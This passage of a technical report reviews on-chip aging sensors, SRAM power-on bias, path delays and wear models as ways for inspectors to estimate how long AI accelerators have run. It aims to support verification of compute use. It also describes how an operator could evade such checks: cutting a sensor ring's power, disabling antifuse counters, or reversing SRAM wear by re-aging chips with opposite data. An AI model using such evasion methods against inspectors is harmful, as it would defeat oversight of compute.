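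### Why the designers wanted speed

BTI begins to fade within microseconds after the voltage drops, so an instrument that removes the stress and then measures slowly will miss part of the wear. According to Satapathy, earlier experiments with changing supply voltages took their first readings tens or hundreds of seconds after each change. The fastest part of the recovery was over in less than 100 microseconds. A beat of 100 cycles at 500 million cycles a second lasts 0.2 microseconds.

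Satapathy wanted to follow this fast phase because modern processors keep changing their supply voltage to save power. The usual procedure was to bring both rings to the chip's normal voltage for the reading, but even a brief change would have added or removed some of the wear being measured. Satapathy left the stressed ring alone and matched the protected ring's voltage to it, but this aged the protected ring a little at each reading, especially at high voltage.

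The solution was to use eight protected rings in rotation. Each ring took a reading and then stayed off while the other seven took theirs. Three rounds gave 24 readings. The chip stored all 24 counts before sending any out, so that data transfer didn't interrupt the series. A protected ring was on for about 1 percent of the time in the worst case and 0.0003 percent in a typical measurement. The test chip, made with a 65-nanometer process, gave its first reading 1 microsecond after a voltage change. Recovery followed the logarithm of time from that point until the run ended at one second.

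An inspector who arrives months later gains little from such a fast measurement, because the wear that recovers quickly after a chip is switched off will already have disappeared. The inspector also has time to use a plain counter, which would reach about 500,000 in a thousandth of a second and could in principle resolve a change of 0.0002 percent. Temperature and voltage would disturb the reading far more than that, so the inspector mainly needs the odometer for its second ring, to correct for them.

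BTI starts again as soon as the chip has power, and Satapathy's ring slowed measurably within the first second. If an inspector read one chip immediately and another after a minute, the second reading would include more new wear. Inspectors should therefore read every chip at the same interval after power-on, on every visit.

### Separating the kinds of wear

One pair of rings gives the total slowdown from BTI and HCD. This is a serious limitation for an inspector, because only HCD depends mainly on switching. The Minnesota group's *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB*, presented in 2009 and published in full in 2010, describes a 65-nanometer test chip that separates the two effects. (HCI is another name for HCD, and TDDB is oxide breakdown.) The chip had two stressed rings. One aged from both BTI and HCD and the other from BTI alone, which is possible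 because BTI needs only a voltage on the gate, while HCD needs a current through the channel. Subtracting the second ring's slowdown from the first's leaves the part due to HCD. The group took measurements over a range of stress conditions, with a precision finer than a trillionth of a second.

Suppose after six months the BTI-only ring has slowed by 1.0 percent and the other by 1.5 percent, so HCD accounts for 0.5 percentage points. Had the second ring switched for three times as many hours, HCD would account for about 0.87 points, assuming an exponent of 0.5. The total slowdown would be only 24 percent larger, but the HCD part would be 73 percent larger. Subtracting one slowdown from the other also increases the error. If each is uncertain by 0.05 percentage points, their difference is uncertain by about 0.07, or 14 percent of the smaller HCD figure, which would still be small enough to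 tell the two cases apart.

This makes the all-in-one odometer the most promising of the Minnesota designs for checking accelerator use, but only if its rings undergo the right stress. An odometer measures the wear of its own transistors, which may differ from that of the circuits around it. If its ring switched whenever the accelerator had power, the reading would reflect power-on hours, regardless of how much computing the chip did. To track utilization, the ring would have to switch only while the arithmetic units were working, perhaps triggered by the signal that turns on their clock. This is an inference from how the circuit works, and somebody would have to design and test such a version.

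A single ring also contains few transistors, and chance affects how much each of them ages. In 2011 the Minnesota group published an array of odometers for collecting statistics on aging, which Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues mention in *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*. Measuring many rings under the same stress shows how much wear varies by chance. If the rings vary independently, the average of 100 has a tenth of the random error of a single ring. Averaging does not remove an error that all the rings share, such as a wrong assumption about temperature.

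The group's aim was still reliability engineering. In *Silicon odometers*, Wang, Keane and colleagues (2014) hoped that such sensors would help collect reliability data from equipment in the field. A sensor for that purpose can age at the same rate as the rest of the chip, but one meant to detect used chips works better if it ages faster.

### Wires that fail on schedule

Electromigration sensors use wires in place of transistors. In *EM-Based on-Chip Aging Sensor* (2015), He, Huang and Tan proposed one for detecting used chips. Their patent application, *On-Chip Aging Sensor and Counterfeit Integrated Circuit Detection Method* (2017), describes how it works. A constant current flows through several parallel wires whenever the chip has power. A reference wire carries current only during a reading, so it hardly wears. When the resistance of the parallel wires has risen by 10 percent, a comparator,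 which shows which of two voltages is higher, changes its output from 0 to 1.

The inventors choose the length of the wires and the current so that this happens after a planned time, such as one year. The output shows only whether that time has passed. To estimate use more finely, a chip would need several sensors with different planned lifetimes, and the application proposes a series from one to ten years. Ten sensors of ten wires each would take up at most 0.02 percent of a chip measuring 5 by 5 millimeters.

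In 1,000 simulated runs, a single wire designed to last a year failed within 5 percent of its expected lifetime 88.64 percent of the time. With six wires, the figure was 98.66 percent. Both figures depend on the simulation's assumption that wire lifetimes vary by about 3 percent (a variance of 0.001 in the logarithm), and the single-wire result follows directly from it. When Tan and colleagues doubled the variance, the six-wire figure fell to 92 percent. They did not settle how many wires a sensor needs, which they left to measurements on real chips.

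Temperature is a bigger problem for an inspector than this random variation. By the earlier estimate for copper wires, a sensor designed to trip after a year at 80 °C might take seven years at 60 °C. The application describes the sensor's response to temperature as an advantage, and it does help predict when a chip will fail, but it makes the sensor worse at counting hours of use.

The one-year sensor would also show little after only six months of use, because in simulation its resistance didn't begin to rise until about 0.68 years, when voids opened in the wires. A sensor for shorter periods needs longer wires and more area. *Detection of Counterfeited ICs Via On-Chip Sensor and Post-Fabrication Authentication Policy* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined a ring oscillator for short periods of use with wires for long ones. In the paper's simulation of a five-stage ring, the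 slowdown flattened so much over the years that a 1 percent uncertainty in frequency made the estimate of use uncertain by about 30 months. If an odometer's resolution of 0.01 percent were the only source of error, that uncertainty would shrink to about nine days. In practice, temperature and the choice of wear model would add far more uncertainty than the reading itself.

### Sensors for catching used chips

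The buyer of a supposedly new chip usually has no baseline reading. Most sensors built for such buyers work like an odometer, comparing a stressed ring with a protected ring on the same chip that serves as the baseline. *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs* (Shakya, Guin and colleagues, 2015) singles out this kind as the most notable. Two new rings are never exactly alike, so even an unused chip shows some gap between their readings. The buyer must therefore pick a threshold above which the gap counts as evidence of use. Where the ranges for new and used chips overlap, the test will reject some new chips and accept some used ones.

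The shortest period of use such a sensor can detect depends on how quickly the effect of wear exceeds that of manufacturing differences. Alnuayri and colleagues describe successive versions of one design. The original 2012 sensor needed a month of use, partly because only half of the inverters in its stressed ring underwent BTI. A version published in 2016 stressed all of them and could detect three days of continuous use, but still made some errors. Its designers reduced the errors by using several pairs of rings and either averaging them or selecting among them, which took up more chip area.

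In *Exploiting Accelerated Aging Effect for On-line Configurability and Hardware Tracking*, You and Gu (2017) draw similar limits from earlier work, including *Low-cost on-chip structures for combating die and IC recycling* (Guin, Zhang and colleagues, 2014). They put the minimum detectable use at three to fifteen days. In their own simulation of an 11-stage ring at 0 °C, which they call optimistic, wear exceeded the random differences between rings only after more than eight hours of uninterrupted stress.

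Measurements are scarcer than simulations in this field. Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014), in *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, tested paired rings both in simulation and on 90-nanometer chips, and reported that the rings could identify used chips. Kim, Tan and colleagues used only simulation, with 1,000 virtual sensors for each case. Every sensor that had aged for three months was distinguishable from every new one at the manufacturing variation they expected, but the two groups overlapped when the variation was much larger.

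An inspector with a baseline reading could do better than a buyer, because subtracting the baseline from a later reading removes the fixed differences between the two rings. But figures such as "three days" apply only to chips that start out new. With the exponent of 0.2 used earlier for BTI, a new chip acquires in its first three days a third of the wear it will have after two years. A chip that has already been under stress for two years adds less than a thousandth to its wear in the next three days. Such sensors could therefore reveal the use of a chip declared to be a new spare, but they would be close to useless for detecting a weekend's use of an old, retired chip.

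#### Reading leakage instead of speed

Some designs look for a property that changes more than frequency does. Alnuayri and colleagues chose the small current that leaks through a transistor when it is off, which depends exponentially on the threshold voltage *V*t:

*I* ∝ exp(−*qV*t/*nkT*).

Here *q* is the charge of an electron, and *n* is a constant that depends on how the transistor is made. At room temperature and with *n* = 1.5, a rise of 0.01 volts in the threshold cuts the leakage by 23 percent but slows an inverter by only 2 to 4 percent. The sensor measures the leakage by turning a ring off and timing how long its output takes to drain to a tenth of the supply voltage. As the transistors age, they leak less, so the output takes longer to drain.

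The researchers simulated a 51-stage ring at 25 °C with aging models for GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometer process. After 15 days, the shortest period they tried, the draining time had increased by 14.7 percent and the frequency had fallen by 5 percent. After three years, the draining time had increased by 60.5 percent and the frequency had fallen by 23.7 percent. *Recycled IC Detection through Aging Sensor* (Rossi, Tenentes and colleagues, 2018) had earlier applied the idea to whole blocks of circuitry, by timing how fast a block's internal supply line drains after the chip disconnects it to save power. In the paper's simulations, that time more than tripled after a month of use.

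The greater sensitivity also helps somewhat with measuring the amount of use. In the 22-nanometer simulation, going from six months to twelve increased the frequency loss by 15 percent, as the power law predicts for a doubling of time, and increased the change in draining time by 26 percent. But leakage is also very sensitive to heat. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, warming the chip from 25 to 35 °C during the reading would increase the leakage by more than a third, enough to hide a threshold shift of 0.01 volts. A protected ring beside the stressed one can cancel much of this effect. *Differential Aging Sensor using Sub-threshold Leakage Current to Detect Recycled ICs* (2021), the longer version of Alnuayri and colleagues' work, also proposes a smaller sensor with only one ring and a stored baseline. Without a second ring, the inspector would have to reproduce or correct for the conditions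 under which the manufacturer took the baseline.

#### Aging a small circuit on purpose

You and Gu found ordinary wear too slow for detecting use that lasts only seconds, so they designed a circuit that wears out quickly each time the chip starts up. The circuit contains pairs of matched p-type transistors. For two seconds, a built-in voltage generator puts about 2.2 volts, twice the normal supply, across one transistor of each pair, while the rest of the circuit stays within safe limits. Even in the cold, and after allowing for recovery, this raises the transistor's threshold voltage by about 20 millivolts. The circuit then compares the two transistors and outputs a 1 if the stressed one is weaker.

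One pair proves little. On a chip that has never run, the output is as random as a coin toss, and on a used chip, a large manufacturing difference can outweigh the wear. You and Gu therefore used 22 pairs and classified a chip as used if no more than four of them gave a 0. The chance that an unused chip passes for a used one is the chance of at most four tails in 22 tosses:

(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² = 0.22 percent.

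The calculated total failure rate, which also counts used chips that the test misses, was 0.3 percent. In a more detailed simulation of 5,000 chips, it took 23 pairs to reach the same rate. With 200 seconds of stress, nine pairs would be enough. All of these results come from simulations of a 45-nanometer process.

An inspector could use this circuit as a seal. In the earlier example, the operator might have declared 2,000 accelerators to be unused spares. If each contained such a circuit, a single start-up would leave a mark that the inspector could read later. About four of the 2,000 would look used even if none had ever been started, so one positive result would prove nothing, but a hundred would be hard to explain. The design can also count start-ups, up to a fixed number, by assigning a new row of pairs to each one. But it doesn't record what happened between start-ups, so an accelerator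 started once and run for six months would look the same as one run for a minute.

### A stored number or a physical change

The other sensor in Zhang and Tehranipoor's paper counts clock cycles, or changes on a selected set of internal wires, and saves the total in antifuses. An antifuse is a tiny element that has a high resistance until a high voltage breaks it down and makes it permanently conductive. This change can't be reversed by ordinary electrical means, so the saved total can only increase. Zhang and Tehranipoor report that this method accurately identifies used chips, even after a very short period of use.

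Kim, Tan and colleagues raise two objections to such counters. The first is that a counter takes up a large area, especially if it has to be accurate. That may matter for a cheap component, but it is a weak objection for an accelerator, because a chip that used up one antifuse per hour would need 43,800 of them for five years, equivalent to about 5.5 kilobytes of memory. The second is that a counter records the same time whatever the temperature, and so misjudges how much the chip has aged. For an inspector who wants to know the hours and not the chip's condition, this would be the counter's main advantage.

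A counter of clock cycles comes close to measuring power-on hours if the clock never stops. A counter of signal changes on well-chosen wires in the arithmetic units would come closer to measuring utilization, and it could settle the dispute over 30 or 90 percent utilization far more precisely than any odometer. It wouldn't need a temperature history or a model of wear, and its reading wouldn't fade.

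A counter's total is reliable only if the activity signal reaches the counter, the counter adds correctly, and the chip supplies the voltage that breaks down the antifuses. If someone disables any of these steps, the accelerator can keep computing while the total stays the same, and the antifuses would preserve that incorrect total.

Wear needs no such path to accumulate. Transistors that do the computing age because voltage and current are present in them, and nobody can prevent that while still using them. But wear is an imprecise measure of use, because it depends on heat and voltage and partly fades. A dedicated odometer's ring also ages physically, but an operator who could cut the ring's power while the rest of the chip ran could stop the odometer, just as a counter can be stopped. Counter readings and wear measurements would be most useful together. If a counter showed 1,300 hours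 of computing but the chip was far more worn than others with the same count and a similar temperature history, the inspector would have reason to doubt the counter.

Kim, Tan and colleagues use antifuses to store the chip's identity and activation date, but keep the ring's original frequency, which serves as the baseline, in a database at the company that designed the chip. This saves the area that a protected ring would take up, but without that ring, the effects of temperature and voltage during the reading no longer cancel out. Under an international agreement, both sides would also have to trust the database.

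### Monitors in commercial chips

Chip companies already sell ways to track a chip's condition in service, which they call silicon lifecycle management. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Silicon Lifecycle Management Gains Traction, But It's Complicated*, Stephen Pateras of the design-software company Synopsys describes monitors for temperature, voltage and delays along signal paths. An owner who sees signs of aging can take the device out of circulation or switch to spare circuitry. A path-delay monitor could suit an inspector better than an odometer in one way, since it would measure circuits that do real work rather than a ring built only to measure wear.

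The article concludes that the chip industry has not yet broadly adopted lifecycle management. It gives no example of an accelerator maker that documents a wear monitor, so an inspector shouldn't assume that a given accelerator has one or that outsiders can read it. Any such monitors serve the chip's maker and owner. Pateras describes nine layers of hardware and software, from the monitors through on-chip firmware to analysis in the cloud. An inspector who received only the final output would have to trust every layer below it, much as they would have to trust ordinary activity logs.

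Accelerators may nevertheless contain some of the necessary parts. Alnuayri and colleagues point out that modern chips already include ring oscillators, which manufacturers use to check how a production run turned out. If a manufacturer recorded the rings' frequencies at the factory and gave inspectors access, the rings could provide a rough baseline. However, rings that run only during factory tests would have aged little, so they would work better as protected references than as records of use.

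Chipmakers could add a purpose-built odometer only to a new generation of chips. Vikram Karvat of Movellus, which sells on-chip monitoring products, says a chip whose design starts today might reach customers in two years and stay in service for another three. For most of that time, an inspector would still be examining accelerators designed before anyone asked for an odometer.

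## Signs of use in chips without an odometer

In an accelerator without an odometer, signs of use have to come from circuits that serve other purposes. The best-studied candidate is static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the logic. Each SRAM cell contains two matching halves, and comparing them cancels most of the chip-wide effects of temperature and manufacturing, much as an odometer's protected ring does. This comparison was developed for chip buyers.

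### How stored data wears a memory cell

An SRAM cell stores one bit in two inverters, with the output of each connected to the input of the other. If the first output is high, the second is low, which keeps the first high. The opposite arrangement is just as stable, so the cell can hold a 1 or a 0 for as long as it has power.

When the power comes on, both outputs start low and the p-type transistor in each inverter begins to pull its output up. The transistor with the lower threshold voltage turns on first, and its rising output shuts off the other one, which sets the bit. Because manufacturing never makes the two sides quite equal, most cells power on to the same value every time. In the rest, the mismatch is so small that electrical noise determines the value.

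BTI shifts this balance according to the data in the cell. While the cell holds a 1, the p-type transistor on the high side is on and ages, and its counterpart is off. If the aging transistor's threshold rises by more than the original mismatch, the other transistor turns on first at the next power-up, and the cell starts at 0. Storing either value for a long time thus makes the cell more likely to power on to the opposite value. A cell that spends half its time at each value ages equally on both sides and shows no sign of use, however long it has run.

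Wear affects the power-on value of only the more evenly balanced cells, so the method needs thousands of them. Suppose the mismatches follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and storing 0s has raised one threshold in every cell by *d*. Then

share of cells that power on to 1 = Φ(*d*/*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 50 percent without wear and 54 percent when *d* is a tenth of *s*. For small amounts of wear, the excess over 50 percent is nearly proportional to *d*, so it flattens over time just as BTI does.

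### Five years of wear in a week

Harrison Williams and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested the idea in *Silicon Dating* on the MSP430G2553, a Texas Instruments microcontroller with 512 bytes of SRAM. They ran the chips at 80 °C and at 4.75 volts instead of the normal 3.3, and calculated that each hour caused as much wear as 280 hours of ordinary use, so 156 hours amounted to about five years. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed constants. Changing only the time exponent in their formula, from 0.25 to 0.2, would make the same 156 hours equivalent to about twenty years.

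They first aged six chips whose memory held only 1s or only 0s. In the chips that held 0s, the average chance of a cell powering on to 1 rose by 8.8 percentage points. In the formula above, that is wear of about a fifth of *s*. The average varied among new chips with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so the worn ones stood out clearly.

Ordinary programs store an uneven mix of 0s and 1s. In five typical programs for small devices, including a sorting routine and a digital filter, the average bit was a 1 only 22.7 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues aged one chip with each program. They then applied the measured changes to 1,000 simulated chips, modeled on 18 real new ones, and compared these with 1,000 simulated new chips, so guessing would have been right half the time. A chip counted as used if its memory leaned far enough in the expected direction. When the researchers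 knew which program had run, they considered only the cells whose stored bit never changed.

| Conditions | Program unknown | Program known |
|---|---|---|
| About five months of use | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| Five years of use | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| Five years, new chips about half as varied | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| Five years, new chips about twice as varied | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Memory filled with English text | 69.7% | 63.6% |

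The 84.1 percent figure assumes no knowledge of the program but uses the memory layout of this type of chip, in which alternating bands of cells tend toward 0 and 1. Without the layout, the paper gives 79.3 percent in one place and 83.1 percent in another. English text was difficult because its standard encoding fixes only the top bit of each byte at 0, so just 13 percent of the bits never changed. Knowing the program made the result worse because restricting the test to those bits discarded too much information.

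If this test worked as well on the 2,000 supposedly unused spares in the running example as it did on the microcontrollers, about 340 would look used even if none had ever run. If 200 of them had secretly run for five years, about 476 would look used. That difference is far larger than chance would produce, so the inspector could tell that some chips had been used, but not which ones. However, the inspector would need to know the false-alarm rate accurately, and measuring 18 new chips is not enough to establish it.

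More than 60 percent of the five-year shift in the score appeared within the first 4.6 months. Very short use was hard to detect. Even when the memory held only one value, accuracy took about a week to begin improving and reached 64.9 percent after a month. The method is therefore best suited to a new chip that has run for several months.

Williams and colleagues also left the five program-aged chips unpowered at room temperature for six weeks. Accuracy fell by about 7 percent, so most of the signal survived a delay similar to one an inspector might face.

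They estimated how long deliberate reversal would take but did not test it. An adversary would fill the memory with the opposite data and age the chip again under high voltage. Undoing five years of wear this way would take seven days per chip. Many chips have a built-in regulator that blocks the extra voltage, and on one of these, the MSP432, undoing the same wear with heat alone would take about 2.8 years. The researchers concluded that this would deter most dealers, who are after profit. An operator hiding a forbidden training run might accept a higher cost and could treat thousands of chips at once. But if heat sped up wear in an accelerator only as much as in the MSP432, undoing six months of wear with heat alone would take more than three months, and the chips could do no useful work during that time.

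### Fifty percent as a baseline

A buyer has no baseline reading, so Guin, Wang and colleagues, in *Detecting Recycled SoCs by Exploiting Aging Induced Biases in Memory Cells*, assumed that a new SRAM powers on with equal numbers of 1s and 0s. They tested standalone Microchip memory chips, each with about 64,000 cells. Over 100 power-ups of a new chip, the share of 1s stayed close to 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. The share rose by about 2 points after the chips had held only 0s for a day at room temperature, and by about 4 points after a week.

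The shift was much smaller when the data were better balanced. Guin and colleagues aged five new chips for 14 days with different proportions of 0s, rewriting the contents every five minutes. The share of 1s rose by 4.20 points with all 0s, 2.20 points with 80 percent 0s and 0.63 points with 60 percent. The all-0s chip had already shifted by about 2.3 points after one day, so a shift of about that size could mean one day of use or two weeks, depending on the data. Telling used chips from new ones is therefore a much weaker result than estimating hours of use, because it requires only a shift too large for a new chip. Estimating hours also requires knowing what the memory held.

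Recovery was modest here too. One chip lost about 16 percent of its shift after a day on the shelf, and another lost 22 percent after ten days.

The assumption of equal numbers does not hold for every type of chip. *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) also makes it, on the grounds that manufacturing differences have a bell-shaped distribution. That accounts for random mismatches but not for a bias that the layout causes in every chip of a model. The new microcontrollers in *Silicon Dating* had average shares of 51.9 percent (MSP430), 49.5 percent (MSP432) and 46.8 percent (EFM32). The EFM32 has more than 260,000 cells, so chance alone should move its share by only about 0.1 percentage points. Only two EFM32s were measured, but a buyer who expected 50 percent would have rejected both as used. An inspector would need either a baseline reading of each accelerator or readings from new accelerators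 of the same model.

### Estimating how long a chip has run

In *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) estimated how long chips had been used, not only whether they had been used. They examined 154 microcontroller boards in a public testbed in France, which had aged naturally over two to 18 months of use. From 1,000 power-on patterns per board, they calculated 56 features, such as the share of 1s and how it changed from one end of the memory to the other. They trained models on 107 boards and tested them on the other 47.

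The best model accounted for 77 percent of the variation in usage time, with an average error of about 24 percent. Sorting the boards into two classes, under and over nine months of use, gave an F1 score of 0.94 (a measure that counts both false and missed assignments, where 1 is perfect). With six-month classes, the score fell to about 0.65.

An average error of 24 percent would be small enough to distinguish between two accounts of usage time that differ by a factor of three. But this experiment counted the hours for which people had booked a board, and the researchers did not know what the boards had been doing, so its measure of usage was closer to power-on hours than to utilization. To build a similar model for accelerators, an inspector would need many accelerators whose histories both sides trusted.

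The patterns also depended on the variety of software a chip had run. Lanzieri and colleagues read seven other microcontrollers that had run a single program for two years at an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The patterns in these chips showed a sharp boundary between the memory the program used and the rest. The testbed boards, which had run many programs, showed no such boundary. An accelerator that served many customers would probably look more like the testbed boards.

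The changes on the testbed were also much subtler than those in Guin's memory chips, which Lanzieri and colleagues suspect is due to different manufacturing processes. Methods that use voltage regulators, the circuits that hold a chip's supply voltage steady, have had a similar problem. Roy, Chen and Forte report in *Self-contained LDO Odometer to Detect Recycled Counterfeit AMS Chips* that readings of wear in stand-alone regulators identified parts with about ten days of use with up to 97 percent accuracy, but that results for regulators inside larger chips were less promising. Good results on a simple component may not carry over to a chip as complex as an accelerator.

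### Reading the memory of an accelerator

An accelerator typically has tens of megabytes of SRAM in its registers, its caches and the scratch memory beside its arithmetic units. Its much larger main memory is DRAM, which stores bits as electric charge and has no paired inverters to compare. In 50 megabytes of SRAM, chance would move the share of 1s by only about 0.002 percentage points, so there are enough cells to measure. The obstacles are access and the data the cells have held. How serious these are has to be inferred from how such chips generally work.

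On a microcontroller, an inspector can load a small program that sends out the memory's contents before anything else writes to it. Lanzieri and colleagues warn that even there, normal start-up code overwrites part of the pattern. On an accelerator, the maker's firmware runs before any program of the inspector's, and its self-tests may write to every cell. Memory with error correction must also be cleared before use, because random contents would not match their check bits. GPU programs can address registers and scratch memory directly, so an inspector might still be able to read some raw contents there. Caches usually don't allow direct access.

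Clearing a memory hides the power-on pattern but leaves the wear in place. The maker could therefore write special firmware that copies the pattern before the memory is cleared. The inspector would then depend on the maker's cooperation, and both sides would need to trust that the firmware reported the pattern accurately. Large memories also replace faulty rows with spare ones at start-up. This is a smaller problem because it would barely change the overall share of 1s, but an inspector who compared individual cells between visits would also need the map of replacements.

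Constantly changing data would cancel some of the wear, but probably not all. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, every number with an absolute value between about 0.00003 and 1 has the same first four bits after the sign bit, one 0 and three 1s. If numbers in that range always occupied the same positions in memory, a quarter of the cells would age in a fixed direction, about the same proportion as in two of the five microcontroller programs. More of these cells would lean toward 0 than toward 1, the reverse of the usual pattern in microcontrollers. The inspector would do better to analyze each bit position separately than to count all the 1s together. Other number formats, and circuits that rearrange data before storing it, could weaken or remove the effect.

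In the dispute over 30 or 90 percent utilization, what the memory holds when the chip is idle matters most. Suppose an idle accelerator keeps its memory powered and filled with 0s, while a busy one stores equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The average cell would then hold a 0 85 percent of the time at 30 percent utilization, and 55 percent of the time at 90 percent utilization. Going by Guin's measurements, the less heavily used chip would have the more skewed memory. If idle memory lost power instead, the heavily used chip could have the larger skew. An inspector who didn't know which case applied could therefore mistake heavy use for light use, or the reverse. Knowing which applied might let the inspector tell them apart, provided the operator had not changed what idle memory held.

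### Slower logic and higher minimum voltage

Wear also slows the paths that signals take through ordinary logic. To measure this slowing, a tester sends a signal change down a path and shortens the clock period until the change arrives too late. The slowest path in use determines the chip's maximum clock frequency. If wear slowed that path by 1 percent, a limit of 1,800 megahertz would fall to about 1,782.

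The lowest voltage at which a chip still works gives similar information. Lowering the supply voltage at a fixed clock speed slows every path until one fails. If aging has raised the transistor threshold voltages along that path by 0.01 volts, the supply voltage must be about 0.01 volts higher to restore the original difference between the two.

A buyer cannot tell such small changes from the differences between new chips. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) addresses the case where the buyer has no chip known to be new for comparison. It also describes an earlier classifier that learned from the leakage current, maximum frequency and minimum voltage of brand-new chips. According to *Silicon Dating*, the best non-destructive test of this general kind classified only 19.2 percent of used microcontrollers correctly. These methods would be more promising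 for inspections than their record with buyers suggests if inspectors had a baseline reading of each accelerator and kept the temperature and test program the same on both visits.

A simple version of the test might need little help from the chip's maker. The inspector could run a demanding calculation with a known answer, then raise the clock or lower the voltage until errors appeared. Firmware normally limits both settings, so the inspector would at least need permission to exceed the limits. The test would also measure whichever path failed first, which might be in a cache or a control circuit rather than in the arithmetic units.

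Choosing the path requires the maker's test circuitry. In a common design called scan, the chip's storage elements are linked in long chains, and a tester can shift values in and out through them. *A Zero-Cost Detection Approach for Recycled ICs using Scan Architecture* describes how to use these circuits to look for recycled chips. To do this on an accelerator, an inspector would probably need the maker to unlock the chains and supply suitable test patterns. Makers have reason to refuse, because scan can also expose a chip's design and the data inside it.

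FPGAs avoid much of this difficulty because a user can configure the chip's logic as a ring oscillator and measure it. The 2024 review by Lanzieri and colleagues found that methods for monitoring a chip while it operates are used more widely on FPGAs than on microcontrollers or other complex chips. An accelerator's logic is fixed, so an inspector can't configure it as a ring oscillator.

### Transistors at the edge of the chip

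Every chip also has input and output transistors, which carry signals between its internal circuits and the outside. *Validating Supply Chain against Recycled COTS ICs using I/O Pad Transistors* (Mamun et al., 2024) proposes using them as a "zero-area" odometer, meaning one that adds no circuitry to the chip. An earlier paper, *IC age estimation methodology using IO pad protection diodes* (Kalanadhabhatta, Dutt et al., 2021), estimated age from the diodes in a chip's input and output connections that protect it from static electricity.

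An inspector can reach these parts with an instrument outside the chip, without going through the chip's firmware. But an accelerator's connections to main memory are often sealed inside the package, and many of its other connections run to a circuit board to which the chip is soldered. Testing thousands of chips would be practical only if the board had suitable contact points.

Wear on these transistors would also be a poor measure of utilization. It depends on the voltage and traffic at the connection, and a chip can do a lot of arithmetic while exchanging little data with the outside. If the link stays powered while the chip waits for work, the transistors would age then too. Evidence from the pads would thus be more useful for showing that a supposed spare had been switched on than for distinguishing 30 percent utilization from 90 percent.

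## From measured wear to hours of use

An odometer measures the percentage by which a chip has slowed, which an inspector must convert into hours of use. Wear laws predict this slowing from time, temperature, voltage and level of activity. The inspector must work backwards from the slowing to the time, an inverse problem with one measurement and four unknowns. To solve it, the inspector must learn the temperature, voltage and activity level some other way, or measure something else as well.

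### How errors grow

Under constant conditions, everything in the BTI formula except time can go into a single stress factor, *s*. The formula and its solution for time are then

shift = *s* × *t*ⁿ

*t* = (shift/*s*)^(1/*n*).

A small relative error in the shift becomes an error 1/*n* times as large in the time. At *n* = 0.2, a 1 percent error in the shift becomes about 5 percent in the hours, while for HCD with an exponent of 0.5 it becomes about 2 percent. On a ring that has slowed by 1 percent, a 1 percent error in the shift is only 0.01 percent of the ring's frequency. Larger overestimates grow faster, so at *n* = 0.2 a shift measured 10 percent too high gives 61 percent too many hours rather than 50.

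A wrong assumption about *s* does the same damage as a wrong measurement. For temperature, the relative error in time is approximately

*E*ₐΔ*T* / (*nkT*²),

where Δ*T* is the error in the assumed temperature. With an activation energy of 0.1 electronvolts, an error of 5 degrees near 350 kelvins (77 °C) changes the expected shift by about 4.7 percent and the inferred time by about 24 percent. For voltage, an exponent *m* of 3 turns a 1 percent error into 3 percent of the shift and 15 percent of the time.

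The multiplier is larger if the chip was already worn at the baseline reading. After two years under stress, six more months add so little to the total shift that a 1 percent error in the total changes the estimated use in those months by about 25 percent.

The multiplier also depends on the formula used. Sengupta and Sapatnekar consider two models of BTI in *Predicting Circuit Aging Using Ring Oscillators*. In one, the shift grows as the sixth root of time, which gives a multiplier of 6. In the other, it grows with log(1 + *Ct*), where *C* is a constant. If the shift were proportional to that logarithm, the multiplier would be about ln(*Ct*), which keeps rising with use. With an assumed *C* of one per second, it would be about 17 after six months.

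### Measured constants

The 0.2 and 0.1 electronvolt values are illustrative. Sobas and Marc (2023) obtained measured values from nine FPGAs, each with 567 ring oscillators, in *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA*. They aged the chips for 8,000 hours, about eleven months, at temperatures from 25 to 115 °C and voltages from normal to 30 percent above normal. Three boards stopped working before the end, probably because some other component failed.

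These conditions were mild, so the rings slowed by at most about 1 percent, and by about 0.2 percent at 25 °C and normal voltage. Sobas and Marc fitted a power law in time with the usual temperature term, but with exp(*γV*) in place of *V*ᵐ. They compared their constants with those from an earlier study of 28-nanometer FPGAs, which have flat transistors. The last three columns below apply the error rule to both sets of constants. "Signal 0" and "signal 1" give the constant value the rings carried while they aged.

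| Constants | *n* | *E*ₐ (eV) | Time error from 1% of the shift | From 5 °C | From 10 millivolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative (*m* = 3, 0.8 volts) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 16 nm, signal 0 | 0.251 | 0.275 | 4% | 52% | 12% |
| 16 nm, signal 1 | 0.240 | 0.268 | 4% | 53% | 13% |
| 28 nm, signal 0 | 0.262 | 0.089 | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| 28 nm, signal 1 | 0.265 | 0.160 | 4% | 29% | 18% |

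The measured time exponents agree well and are slightly above 0.2, which makes the error in the inferred time slightly smaller. But the 16-nanometer chips, whose FinFETs are closer to those in accelerators, have an activation energy nearly three times the illustrative one. By the rule, a temperature error of 5 degrees would therefore change the inferred time by about half. The rule is only approximate for errors this large, and the hours would come out roughly 70 percent too high or 40 percent too low.

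An inspector also can't use constants fitted to another type of chip. According to the fitted models, the 16-nanometer rings carrying signal 0 aged about a tenth as much as the 28-nanometer ones at normal voltage and 25 °C, but about two-thirds as much at 115 °C and 20 percent above normal voltage. Sobas and Marc suspect that some of the difference between the constants comes from differences in test conditions and modeling methods. They also list an R² of 0.04 for both 16-nanometer fits, which would normally mean that the formula explained almost none of the variation in the measurements. Since they describe the fits as consistent with the measurements, the figure may be a misprint or a different measure of error.

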